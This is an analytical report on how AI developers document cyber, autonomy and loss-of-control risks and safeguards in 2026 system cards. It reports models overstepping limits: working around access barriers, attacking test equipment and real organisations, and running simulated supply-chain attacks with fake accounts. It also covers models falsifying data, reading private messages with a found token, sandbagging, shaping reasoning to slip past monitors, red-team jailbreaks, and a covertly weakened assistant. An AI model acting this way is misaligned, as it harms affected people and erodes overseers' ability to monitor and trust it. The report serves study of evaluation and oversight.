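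The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 table of cyber thresholds gives Anthropic's as the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Anthropic rewrote its policy that month, and neither the Mythos Preview results nor the Mythos 5 summary includes a formal determination of whether the model meets this threshold. Anthropic still restricted access to Mythos Preview because of its cyber skills, so a developer can respond strongly without such a determination. But comparisons with earlier models don't show readers how capable the next model would have to be before Anthropic had to act.

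A model reaches Google's formal threshold, Cyber Uplift Level 1, when it helps enough with high-impact cyberattacks to increase expected harm on a severe scale. This definition covers the consequences of an attack but, unlike OpenAI's, does not specify the targets or how much a human may contribute. Google said that Gemini 4 Argon might be approaching this level. That is a weaker claim than OpenAI's August statement about Astra, because a model can approach a threshold without reaching it. Google still added safeguards in response to Argon's increased capabilities.

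Mowshowitz found many scores in Google's report impossible to interpret. He also accused Google of switching its baseline between two older Gemini models so that Argon always came out ahead. His clearest example, however, concerns flattery of users, not cyberattacks.

A threshold can also describe a result that testers could try to reproduce. Meta's framework, as the Frontier Model Forum quotes it, includes the automated compromise of a corporate-scale network whose software is fully patched and whose users need more than a password to log in. A developer could build such a network and test a model on it. Thresholds that refer to "significant" help leave more to judgement, and the Forum notes that developers do not yet agree on what such terms mean or on what counts as good security.

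### The UK institute's range and other outside results

The AI Security Institute has a cyber range that requires an attacker to complete 32 steps. In April 2026, Mythos Preview finished the whole range in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes this as a significant improvement on multi-step attacks, alongside continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges. In May, the institute reported that a later saved version of the model had finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10.

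Small improvements at each step can make a large difference on a range this long. If, as a simplified example, all 32 steps were equally hard, each attempt were independent and the model could not retry a step, it would need to succeed at about 96% of steps to finish 30% of its attempts, and at about 98% to finish 60%.

Ten attempts are also too few for a precise comparison. The 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally capable, nine successes in their 20 combined attempts would split at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 by chance about 37% of the time. The results show that both versions can finish the range, but on their own they are weak evidence that the newer one is better.

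According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, an early version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, but the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Some of the published benchmark results came from the early version, which led some observers to conclude that the two models were about equal. A score is hard to use if readers don't know exactly which version of the model produced it.

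Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview includes a page on outside cyber tests of an early snapshot of the model. It was the first model to complete one of the private test ranges, which simulates a corporate network attack that would take an expert more than ten hours. According to the card, this shows that the model can attack at least small company networks with weak security and no active defences. The model failed a range that simulated industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. It was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, so the results are a lower bound on its ability.

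Anthropic does not name the tester or give the number of attempts on that page, so readers cannot tell whether these are the UK institute's results or how often the model succeeded. OpenAI names Irregular in its cards and gives success rates or numbers of challenges solved, including results that complicate its own conclusions. Both developers decide how to summarise the findings in their cards. Readers can check that summary when an evaluator also publishes its own account, as the UK institute does. An independent account can also cover later versions of the model, which a card written for the release may not include.

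### When models pass nearly every test

In April 2026, Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic had selected from Cybench, a public capture-the-flag (CTF) benchmark, in every one of ten attempts. Anthropic concluded that the benchmark was no longer informative enough about the best models. The company began to rely more on CyberGym and on work with real software, and questioned whether to keep reporting CTF results.

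OpenAI's tests became too easy just as quickly. In March, OpenAI still used CTFs, CVE-Bench and its cyber range to assess GPT-5.4 Thinking. By September, the Astra card included none of the three, and OpenAI had retired the CTFs and CVE-Bench because models were scoring too close to the maximum. One of the replacements, SRE-Bench, tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without its source code. Although SRE-Bench was new to OpenAI's cards, Astra solved 99.2% of it within four attempts.

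A near-perfect score can still be evidence of a skill if the model did not simply remember the answers. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which covers 41 known flaws in the software that runs code from web pages. OpenAI suspects that familiarity with past flaws inflated this score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different published one and used that instead. OpenAI then built a version with 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ends. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two zero-days, so memory alone does not explain its performance.

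Saturation is a bigger problem for comparisons and for claims that a capability is absent. Epoch AI found that near-maximum scores had hidden the lead that the April version of Mythos Preview held over GPT-5.5 in exploit development. OpenAI's method for GPT-5.3-Codex has the same weakness. OpenAI could rule out High capability in earlier models because they fell short on at least one of three tests, but once every new model passes all three, the tests can no longer rule it out.

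Changes to tests make it harder to follow progress from one card to the next. OpenAI changed the scoring of ExploitBench between the GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra cards, which raised scores slightly. It also replaced the public grading program for another benchmark after finding that the original misjudged some solutions. Both changes may make the results more accurate, but readers can compare new models with earlier ones only if the card also reports the earlier models' scores under the new rules, as the Astra card does for GPT-5.6 Sol.

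Some tests still leave room for improvement. Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, a set of 869 exploitation challenges, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Models with similar success rates can also differ in cost. On SRE-Bench, Astra used about a quarter as much output text as GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular estimated that each success across its own tests cost about a third as much, assuming the same price per unit of text. Skilled attackers could use the savings to make more attempts or attack more targets.

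Expert tests on real software are now the most informative evidence about the strongest models and the hardest for outsiders to check. OpenAI withheld the names of the browser and operating system, the detailed configurations and the attack methods because people may still be running vulnerable versions. It also reported the flaws to the software's maintainers. Once the maintainers have released fixes and users have installed them, OpenAI could publish the names, the protections in place and the number of failed attempts with much less risk.

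## How autonomous action and loss of control are documented

Developers may use "autonomy" to mean a model's ability to work for long periods without help, its tendency to act without authorization, its ability to copy or sustain itself, or its ability to automate AI research. These do not necessarily go together. For example, a model could work alone for two days and stay within its instructions throughout.

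### A test for each kind of autonomy

Testers measure long unaided work by giving a model a goal that takes many steps and leaving it alone. The AI Security Institute (AISI) did this with Zero Energy, a simulated company network with realistic defences and no deliberately placed way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models had to gain administrative control of the network's research systems, with no guidance beyond that goal. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run and took a median of 42.6 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model, also succeeded every time but needed only 15.4 hours, so the number of hours a model keeps going is a poor measure of its skill. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The conditions favoured the models, because the network had automated protection but no security team to respond, and a misconfigured router gave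 them a better starting position than AISI had intended.

Developers test whether a model respects limits by giving it a legitimate task and putting a barrier in the way. OpenAI built office tasks that begin just after the model has hit a barrier, such as an access-denied error. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without the external safeguards that might have stopped these attempts.

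To copy itself, a model would need its own weights (the numbers that define it), a computer to run them on, and some way to keep running if people tried to shut it down. AISI built the RepliBench benchmark to detect such abilities as they emerge. In a related test described in the Astra card, OpenAI gave Astra ordinary coding work in a reconstruction of the company's systems, along with a secret second task and step-by-step instructions for it. In one run, Astra got a model running outside the company's monitoring, and a monitor that could see Astra's reasoning and actions did not flag it. Because Astra was following instructions and never had to find or pay for a computer of its own, the run is evidence of only one of the skills a self-sustaining model would need.

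Tests of automated AI research use work that researchers actually do. OpenAI collected 41 bugs from its internal research experiments. Each bug had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, equivalent to fixing 32 of them.

### Why ability and tendency need different evidence

Three of these are abilities, so testers can ask for them directly, and one convincing success is enough to show that a model has them, as with hacking skills. Acting without authorization also depends on the model's tendencies. To measure those, testers have to put the model in situations where it might act without authorization, without asking it to, and count how often it does.

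OpenAI used one set-up to study both autonomous action and loss of control. It added a second flag to very difficult hacking problems, placing it inside the test equipment, which the model had no permission to attack. OpenAI designed this test after the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, when its agents broke out of a cyber test and attacked a real company. GPT-5.6 Sol was not told to attack the equipment, but it made a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs.

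In a separate experiment, OpenAI told Astra to attack the same kind of trap, and some attacks succeeded. Astra was therefore able to carry out such attacks but did not do so when it had not been asked to.

A rate of zero is still weak evidence about a tendency. If a behaviour occurs in 1% of runs, a test of 300 runs has about a 5% chance of missing it, and extra runs reduce uncertainty only about the tested situation. OpenAI acknowledges that its trap, which involved two planted services during unusually hard hacking problems, provides little evidence about how Astra would behave in other tasks.

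### Misbehaviour in ordinary work

To get closer to real use, OpenAI reused 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks. It removed the last step of each conversation and had both models produce a new one, while another model simulated the tools. A monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 means an action that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one example, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a service's secret access token and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission.

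Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above (0.063% of tasks), compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Neither model received a level 4 flag, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan. Even at Astra's low rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 630 flags.

The simulation was fairly realistic. When OpenAI asked a model to pick the real conversation from a pair, the model chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time (50% would mean it could not tell them apart). A more serious weakness is that OpenAI's monitor identified misbehaviour by reading the models' written reasoning. Astra's reasoning is shorter and less revealing than GPT-5.6 Sol's, so some of the measured improvement could be due to misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

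Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had three days to test Astra for deception and sabotage. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Astra falsified no labels in another 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. Apollo concluded that these low rates were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, because it had little time to test and Astra often recognised that it was being tested.

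### The UK institute's supply-chain test

When AISI tested Astra before its release, the model completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of simulated runs although nobody had asked for one, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). In such an attack, the attacker plants harmful code in software that other people use and trust. GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none.

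AISI based the scenario on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects. It gave Astra a difficult hacking challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other language models simulated the response to every action, so Astra could not reach any real system. AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers that would normally block this activity. In some runs, Astra created fake identities to deceive developers, or posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

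OpenAI's system card gives a lower figure, reporting that Astra showed this behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not say whether internet access was allowed. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the card, so later runs or a different way of counting may explain the difference. When AISI stated the limits more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. At that rate, a company running 1,000 such tasks would still expect about four violations.

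Astra often asked for permission before acting, which neither of the older models ever did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A monitor that only checked whether the model had asked first would have missed this.

AISI's result reverses the order of the models in OpenAI's trap, where GPT-5.6 Sol attacked often and Astra never did. Skill may explain part of this, because only a capable enough model can complete a supply-chain attack. But AISI also found that Astra engaged in a range of unsanctioned attack activities more often than the older models, so skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Astra may have learned to leave test equipment alone but not other people's software.

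The main doubt about the 29.2% figure is that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated and sometimes correctly noticed errors in the simulation. The result is much less worrying if Astra attacks only when it has correctly concluded that the target is fake. But models from other developers have wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

AISI has also seen agents make unauthorized attacks on real people and organisations, outside a simulation, during one of its own cyber tests. It described the behaviour as "possible, sustained, and new". According to Out-Law News' *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*, the models were Anthropic's Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which together took 19 unsanctioned actions. AISI knew of no resulting harm. GPT-5.6 Sol had therefore already misbehaved in the real world before the later simulation,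 where its rate was 6.3%. The simulated percentages do not predict how often a model would attack in ordinary use, but they measure a behaviour that can happen there.

### Thresholds for automated AI research

Developers worry about automated AI research because a model that can improve AI systems could lead to more dangerous ones sooner, perhaps faster than people can test them. OpenAI tracks this risk in its AI self-improvement category and determined that Astra was below the High threshold.

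The evidence comes from five groups of tasks. In addition to fixing research bugs, the models write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware, solve data science problems, and train and improve small language models. One task asks the model to reach a target quality in as little training time as possible. The score is the share of the original training time that the model saves:

score = (original time − new time) / original time

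The best human solution scores 72.38%, so it takes about 28% of the original time. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI notes that this small task does not show whether a model could design and run the training of a leading AI system.

In another task, the model has five hours and one graphics processor to improve an existing language model. A score of 0 means no improvement, and a score of 1 means the result matches or beats a version that the original developers trained to follow instructions. A second model checks for cheating, such as training on the test questions, and gives any cheating attempt a score of 0.

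Anthropic assesses how its models affect its own research. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, it determined that the model did not cross the threshold for automated AI research, because the model was "not close to substituting" for the company's research scientists and engineers. The model also fell short of the threshold for a dramatic acceleration caused by AI. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its research speed that it attributes to AI.

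A doubling is a demanding standard, because speeding up one part of research leaves the rest as slow as before. Suppose researchers spend 40% of their time writing code and AI makes that part five times faster. The same project takes 68% of the original time, so the researchers are about 1.5 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, they would be only about 1.7 times as fast. A company could therefore use AI for nearly all of its programming and still be below the threshold.

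Google DeepMind has similarly assessed how far AI has automated research within the company, as Mowshowitz notes in his review of the Gemini 4 Argon report.

Measuring a model's effect on a company's research addresses the actual concern more directly than scoring the model on a small training task. However, the effect is harder for outsiders to check, and measuring it can only detect an acceleration that has already begun. OpenAI's tasks can give an earlier warning, and an outside evaluator could repeat some of them. If a developer published both kinds of evidence, its determination would be much easier to judge.

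### Which risks trigger safeguards

Automated AI research is the only kind of autonomy for which all three developers have a formal threshold. They treat unauthorized action and loss of control less consistently.

OpenAI describes unauthorized action mainly in the alignment section of its cards, which has no threshold of its own, and its framework does not include loss of control among the three categories it tracks. The cyber threshold covers some unauthorized actions. After determining that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyber, OpenAI wrote that it needed safeguards against unauthorized actions by the model as well as against malicious users. The threshold therefore covers a model that breaks into a company's servers on its own initiative, but not one that quietly falsifies research data, which could also do serious harm.

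OpenAI also began to require models like Astra to pass alignment tests before employees could use them widely as coding agents. In its account of this rule, OpenAI does not say what test result would block a model from that use. The rule may work well in practice, but outsiders cannot tell how strict it is.

Anthropic has moved toward covering misalignment under its Responsible Scaling Policy. The February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 listed the alignment assessment separately from the dangerous-capability tests that the policy required. By May, the card for Claude Opus 4.8 included "high-stakes misalignment risks" among the evaluations Anthropic ran under the policy. Anthropic also discusses these risks in its Risk Reports.

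Anthropic states its conclusions about alignment risk in words rather than numbers. It rated the risk of Claude Sonnet 5 as "very low", though higher than for previous Sonnet models. The rating doesn't show how much the risk rose, or how much further it could rise before Anthropic would choose a different word. Opus 5 received the same rating, partly because Anthropic had already rated Claude Fable 5 as very low risk and found that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and had no new concerning properties.

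Google DeepMind's framework covers misalignment together with automated AI research. It includes a Tracked Capability Level for stealth and situational awareness, meaning abilities that could let a model evade or undermine human oversight. According to Mowshowitz, Google could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching this level. Google also added separate assessments of Argon's alignment tendencies, including whether it is inclined to use these abilities, and of loss of control as a whole.

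None of the three developers sets a threshold based only on how long a model can work alone. They consider long unaided work indirectly, as when OpenAI used Astra's multi-day browser attack as evidence for the Critical cyber threshold. OpenAI also considers self-replication indirectly, through sabotage tests that include tasks such as moving protected weights, but none of its three tracked categories is about self-replication.

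### How well monitors can follow a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor, usually another model, can read this reasoning for signs of deception or sabotage. Developers rely on this because a harmful plan may be obvious in the reasoning well before it shows in the model's actions.

In their 2026 cards, developers generally describe this reasoning as readable but less dependable than before. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short statement released with Astra, lists the decline among the most important facts about the launch. Astra tends to write less and often leaves out the evidence a monitor would need. Google found a similar limit with Argon, whose reasoning is readable by default. According to Mowshowitz, Argon can often defeat a monitor when it has a reason to, but doing so makes it worse at hard tasks.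 Anthropic's Mythos 5 hid a harmful side task more often after Anthropic searched for a better prompt.

Astra is also much better at controlling its written reasoning. OpenAI gave models problems along with instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol managed this in 16.1% of cases, and the older GPT-5.5 in only 1.7%. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to shape it to mislead a monitor.

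Models can now do some tasks without written reasoning. AISI estimated that Astra, without writing anything down, can solve half of the maths problems that take a human 30.9 minutes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure was 3.6 minutes. Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would make its estimate too high.

Monitors work better when they have access to a model's actions as well as its reasoning. In several of OpenAI's tests, such monitors caught all or nearly all attempts at a harmful task. They are much less useful against sandbagging, because a deliberately wrong answer looks the same as an honest mistake. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

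Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, affects how much confidence readers can have in a "not reached" determination. OpenAI's conclusion that Astra is below High in AI self-improvement assumes that Astra was trying to do well, and OpenAI admits that it probably could not reliably detect covert sandbagging. On the test of dangerous knowledge, Astra concealed its sandbagging only when OpenAI told it to evade detection. But in a different test, telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning led it to write less, and the monitor then missed more.

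OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. When a secret task required long reasoning, a monitor with full access always detected the task. For now, the weakness mainly affects tasks that Astra can do with little or no written reasoning, and AISI's maths result suggests the range of such tasks is growing.

### The argument over a numerical threshold

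OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not set a numerical threshold for loss of control. The caveats in the Astra card are reasons not to set one, although OpenAI does not present them that way. Astra's rate of unauthorized action was 0% in OpenAI's trap and 29.2% in AISI's simulation, so the rate depends heavily on the test. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than it would in real use. OpenAI warns that seeing no failures in a test does not establish that a model will respect every restriction elsewhere. A model could therefore stay below a numerical threshold and still be dangerous, giving its developer false confidence.

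A developer can instead run many different tests and make an overall judgement, which Google calls a holistic assessment. Mowshowitz thinks this works if a company has a strong safety culture and follows the spirit of its rules, but fails completely if its leaders only want to look safe. He considers the major developers' practical decisions reasonable so far, but complains that "no one is willing to commit to anything". In his earlier review *Claude Opus 4.6*, he similarly agreed with Anthropic's decision to release the model but argued that the process behind it was breaking down.

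Mowshowitz's criticism is persuasive because a threshold does not have to measure the probability of losing control. OpenAI uses indicative scores for biology and AI research, none of which measure the probability of a catastrophe. For unauthorized action, a developer could commit to delaying a release if a model exceeded a stated rate of violations under explicit instructions, or if monitors missed more than a stated share of planted sabotage. These numbers would be somewhat arbitrary, as is the 80th percentile of experts that OpenAI uses in one of its virology tests.

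OpenAI has moved partway towards such a commitment. It says it will not accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It does not state the limit but plans to share more about its approach.

If the threshold were a fixed number, developers could train models to pass the test without making them safer elsewhere. They could reduce this risk by keeping the threshold and changing the scenarios. OpenAI built two of its tests of whether Astra respects restrictions after it had finished training the model, so it could not have trained Astra on them.

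## How safeguards and remaining risk are described

A developer's case for releasing a model with dangerous capabilities depends on safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, safeguards at the High and Critical thresholds must leave the associated risks "sufficiently minimized". OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards to require, and the company's leadership can approve or reject its advice.

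A developer can name a safeguard, report a test of it, or argue that it is sufficient. A developer that says it monitors for misuse has only named a safeguard. A test might show that the monitor catches 80% of dangerous requests in a sample. To argue that 80% is sufficient, the developer also has to consider how many attempts an attacker can make, what other obstacles the attacker faces, and how much harm one successful attempt could do.

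The kind of evidence a safeguard needs depends on where it acts. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max System Card* separates safeguards in the model, such as training it to refuse, from safeguards in the product, such as running the model in isolation. More recent cards also cover limits on who can access the model and protections for the developer's own systems.

### Training the model to refuse

OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to help with security work that has both defensive and offensive uses, but to refuse harmful actions such as creating malware. For riskier requests between the two, the model is supposed to give the most useful answer it can without the dangerous details.

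Convincing evidence that this kind of training works would show that the model keeps refusing as attackers adapt and still helps with legitimate work. System cards more often report how well the model follows the developer's policy on a set of test prompts, compared with older models. For example, GPT-5.3-Codex followed OpenAI's cyber policy more closely than GPT-5.2-Codex and slightly less closely than GPT-5.2 Thinking, but this ranking doesn't show whether any of the three is safe enough.

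The tests in the Astra card are more demanding. One used a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get around a model's refusal training. OpenAI took half of them from an attacker model that it had not used to produce training data, so Astra could not simply have learned that attacker's patterns during training. In another test, Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help across a whole series of attacks.

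OpenAI also tested prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the model reads. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23%. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would still have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with about 98% at the earlier rate.

### Classifiers and monitors around the model

For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI added a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier picks out material related to cybersecurity, and a second model assesses how dangerous it is. The results help OpenAI decide which requests to send to a weaker model and which accounts to investigate.

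Recall is the share of dangerous material that such a monitor catches, and precision is the share of its warnings that are correct. On a deliberately difficult test set, the second stage had a recall of 77.8% on prompts and 88.8% on responses. Its precision on responses was 24.1%, so about three in four of those warnings were false alarms. OpenAI accepted the false alarms to catch more dangerous material.

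These figures do not give the catch rate in real use. The test set included examples that an earlier version of the monitor had misclassified, so the second stage may do better on ordinary traffic. But OpenAI set the first stage to catch at least 90% of cyber-related material, so up to 10% of it could never reach the second stage.

OpenAI also paid people to attack the monitor. In 1,375 hours, they found six universal jailbreaks, meaning ones that worked on all six test requests. OpenAI concluded that getting past the monitor takes a lot of effort. But the UK's AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours, and within 200 attempts it worked on 77.8% of the prohibited requests OpenAI supplied. OpenAI noticed that more skilled groups succeeded faster, so the total number of hours is a poor guide to how long an expert would need.

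The paid testers also worked with earlier Codex models, and OpenAI changed the monitor's configuration during the campaign. OpenAI judged that the jailbreaks were no reason to delay the release, given their nature and the other safeguards in place. This judgement depends on the whole set of safeguards, so the test of one monitor cannot establish it.

Anthropic's cyber safeguards for Fable 5 also have two stages. The first, a detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to the second, a separate classifier. Based on its own attacks, a bug bounty and outside testing, Anthropic says that breaking these safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". It added them even though it placed Mythos 5 in the lower of the two cyber risk tiers in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.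 Models in the upper tier can carry out cyber operations completely on their own.

### Restricting who gets access

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a programme that gives vetted users more access for defensive work, which OpenAI launched on the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex. At first, any logged-in user could use the model's advanced cyber abilities. According to the OpenAI card, people who often used the riskier ones then had to verify their identity to keep access. OpenAI also keeps a record of suspicious behaviour for each account and can suspend or ban the user.

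OpenAI was stricter with Astra. It initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers and planned to extend access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. According to Android Central, the public version could do defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security flaws, but OpenAI blocked it from creating exploits.

Safeguards can also differ between products. OpenAI says in its developer documentation that the cyber safeguards in its API, which other companies' software uses to access its models, are not the same as those in Codex. A test of one product therefore doesn't show how well the other is protected.

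OpenAI explains who is eligible for restricted access and acknowledges that vetting can fail. It lists mistaken approvals and banned users who return among the remaining risks of GPT-5.3-Codex, but doesn't estimate how common either would be. To show that restricted access works, a developer could have testers apply under false identities and report how many were approved. It could also report how often banned users return.

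### Protecting the developer's own systems

Safeguards on customer use do not prevent theft of the model or harm it causes before release. In February, OpenAI monitored its employees' use of GPT-5.3-Codex only after the fact. It acknowledged that this could not prevent harm, as adequate safeguards for internal use would need to.

Two incidents in July showed why safeguards matter during internal use as well as in public products. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a long-running model after employees saw failures that its tests had missed. OpenAI restored limited access after adding new tests and a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions. In the other incident, agents taking part in an internal cyber test attacked Hugging Face. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards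 in its public products would have prevented the attack, but the internal test did not use those safeguards.

By August, OpenAI was describing safeguards for each stage of a model's development:

- In training and testing, it requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.
- In its research systems, it isolates code written by models, so that one break-in should not be enough to reach the internet.
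- For Astra, it extended monitoring to all internal use with tools.

It later added a similar monitor to Astra's public release, and it also encrypts Astra's saved versions.

OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system finding something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Even if everything works as planned, a model could keep running for an hour after the system finds a problem. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

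These details make the plan much easier to assess than a promise of "strong security" would. Still, 30 minutes is a target, and readers would learn more from results. OpenAI could simulate break-ins and publish how many its staff stopped and how quickly. An outside auditor could check the results without revealing the design of the defences.

### Scores with safeguards on and off

Tests with and without safeguards measure different things, so one can't replace the other. Tests without safeguards show what the model itself can do, which matters if someone steals it or gets past its protections, while tests with them show what an ordinary user can get.

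Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one model, but Fable 5 scores far lower on cyber tests. Its classifiers detect the cyber tasks and Anthropic has an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead, so Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8. Someone who saw only Fable 5's scores would badly underestimate what a thief could do with the stolen model. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in the same two forms in September.

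Readers can just as easily mistake a result measured without safeguards for a measure of the deployed model's risk. For example, the 29.2% figure from the AI Security Institute's supply-chain test of Astra comes from runs without the cyber classifiers. It is strong evidence of Astra's tendencies, but much weaker evidence of how often the version customers use would complete such an attack.

Refusals can also make a model look less capable. Suppose a model refuses 30% of the questions on a biology test and correctly answers half of the rest. Its score is 35% if refusals count as wrong. OpenAI counts them as correct when it decides whether a model has reached a threshold, which would raise this score to 65%. That probably overstates the model's knowledge, but for a safety decision an overestimate is better than an underestimate. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or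 gave a deliberately limited answer 30% of the time, which explained an apparent drop in its performance.

Outside testers of Fable 5 had a similar problem. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, and that Opus 4.8 took over partway through. The evaluators compared Fable 5 with other models on the tasks it completed alone and, separately, on tasks where Opus 4.8 had contributed. The first comparison comes closer to measuring Fable 5 itself, but it leaves out the tasks that triggered the classifiers, which may be harder or easier than the rest.

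### The hidden limit in Fable 5

At launch on 9 June 2026, Fable 5 had another safeguard that testers could not have separated out in this way. It applied to requests about building leading language models, such as designing the chips or computer systems used to train them. According to the original system card, quoted on the programmer Willison's blog (2026), this safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would keep answering, but Anthropic would make its help less effective, for example by altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity.

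Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. This estimate does not measure how often the safeguard would pick out the right requests. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, Anthropic's launch post described the other new safeguards but omitted this one.

Anthropic explains in the card that it worries about speeding up AI development in general, and in particular about helping other developers build equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Its terms of service already prohibit using Claude to develop competing models, but the developers most willing to break the terms would gain the most if Anthropic did not enforce them. Anthropic says it is uncertain how severe these risks are.

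These are reasons to restrict the model's help, but they don't explain why Anthropic had to hide the restriction. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that critics objected mainly to the secrecy. A user could receive a deliberately weakened answer and mistake it for the model's best work. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could still use the model for its own frontier research.

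Anthropic changed course the day after launch. A spokesperson told Goldman that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Anthropic's 11 June card describes the replacement, which works like Fable 5's other new classifiers. In Anthropic's apps, the latest Opus model answers the request, and users see which model answered. In the API, Anthropic blocks the request and gives a reason, unless the customer has chosen to have another model answer. The card's changelog records the change, though Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* still describes the safeguard as hidden.

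Anthropic warned that the reversal might mean more false alarms for users while it refined the classifiers. But researchers can complain or use another model if they can see a false alarm, whereas a hidden one could put errors into their work or lower Fable 5's score on an outside test without the tester knowing why.

### What developers say about the remaining risk

After listing its safeguards in the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI argues that they are sufficient. It accepts that people may discover new universal jailbreaks, but says the risk is low enough because jailbreaks are hard to find, monitoring can still catch people who use them, and OpenAI can quickly fix those that become public.

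Each reason has a weakness. The AI Security Institute found a jailbreak in only about ten hours. Monitoring produces many false alarms, which OpenAI admits can delay the discovery of real attackers. An attacker who finds a jailbreak has good reason to keep it secret, so responding quickly to public ones may not help. OpenAI may still be right that the safeguards are sufficient together, but it does not estimate how often they would all fail at once.

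The remaining risk is difficult to estimate because safeguards can share weaknesses. Suppose a model refuses 90% of dangerous requests and a monitor catches 90%. Only 1% of requests get past both if their failures are unrelated, but 10% do if the monitor misses exactly the requests that the model fails to refuse. Developers can measure how many requests get past both by testing the safeguards together.

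Anthropic states the remaining risk more directly. It calls the risk that Mythos 5 will contribute to a catastrophe with a known chemical or biological weapon low but "still not negligible". For novel weapons, it calls the risk low but higher than for any previous model, with significant uncertainty. It also says that a sophisticated state making a determined effort could have a "significant chance" of obtaining the model's biological capabilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the model, but it does not believe that such states are currently prioritising this.

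A specific admission like this is more useful to readers than the word "low". For about two weeks, the card's summary described the risk from misaligned behaviour as "low" while a later chapter described it as "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary on 25 June. Without a definition of either term, readers cannot tell whether the difference mattered.

### Safety cases

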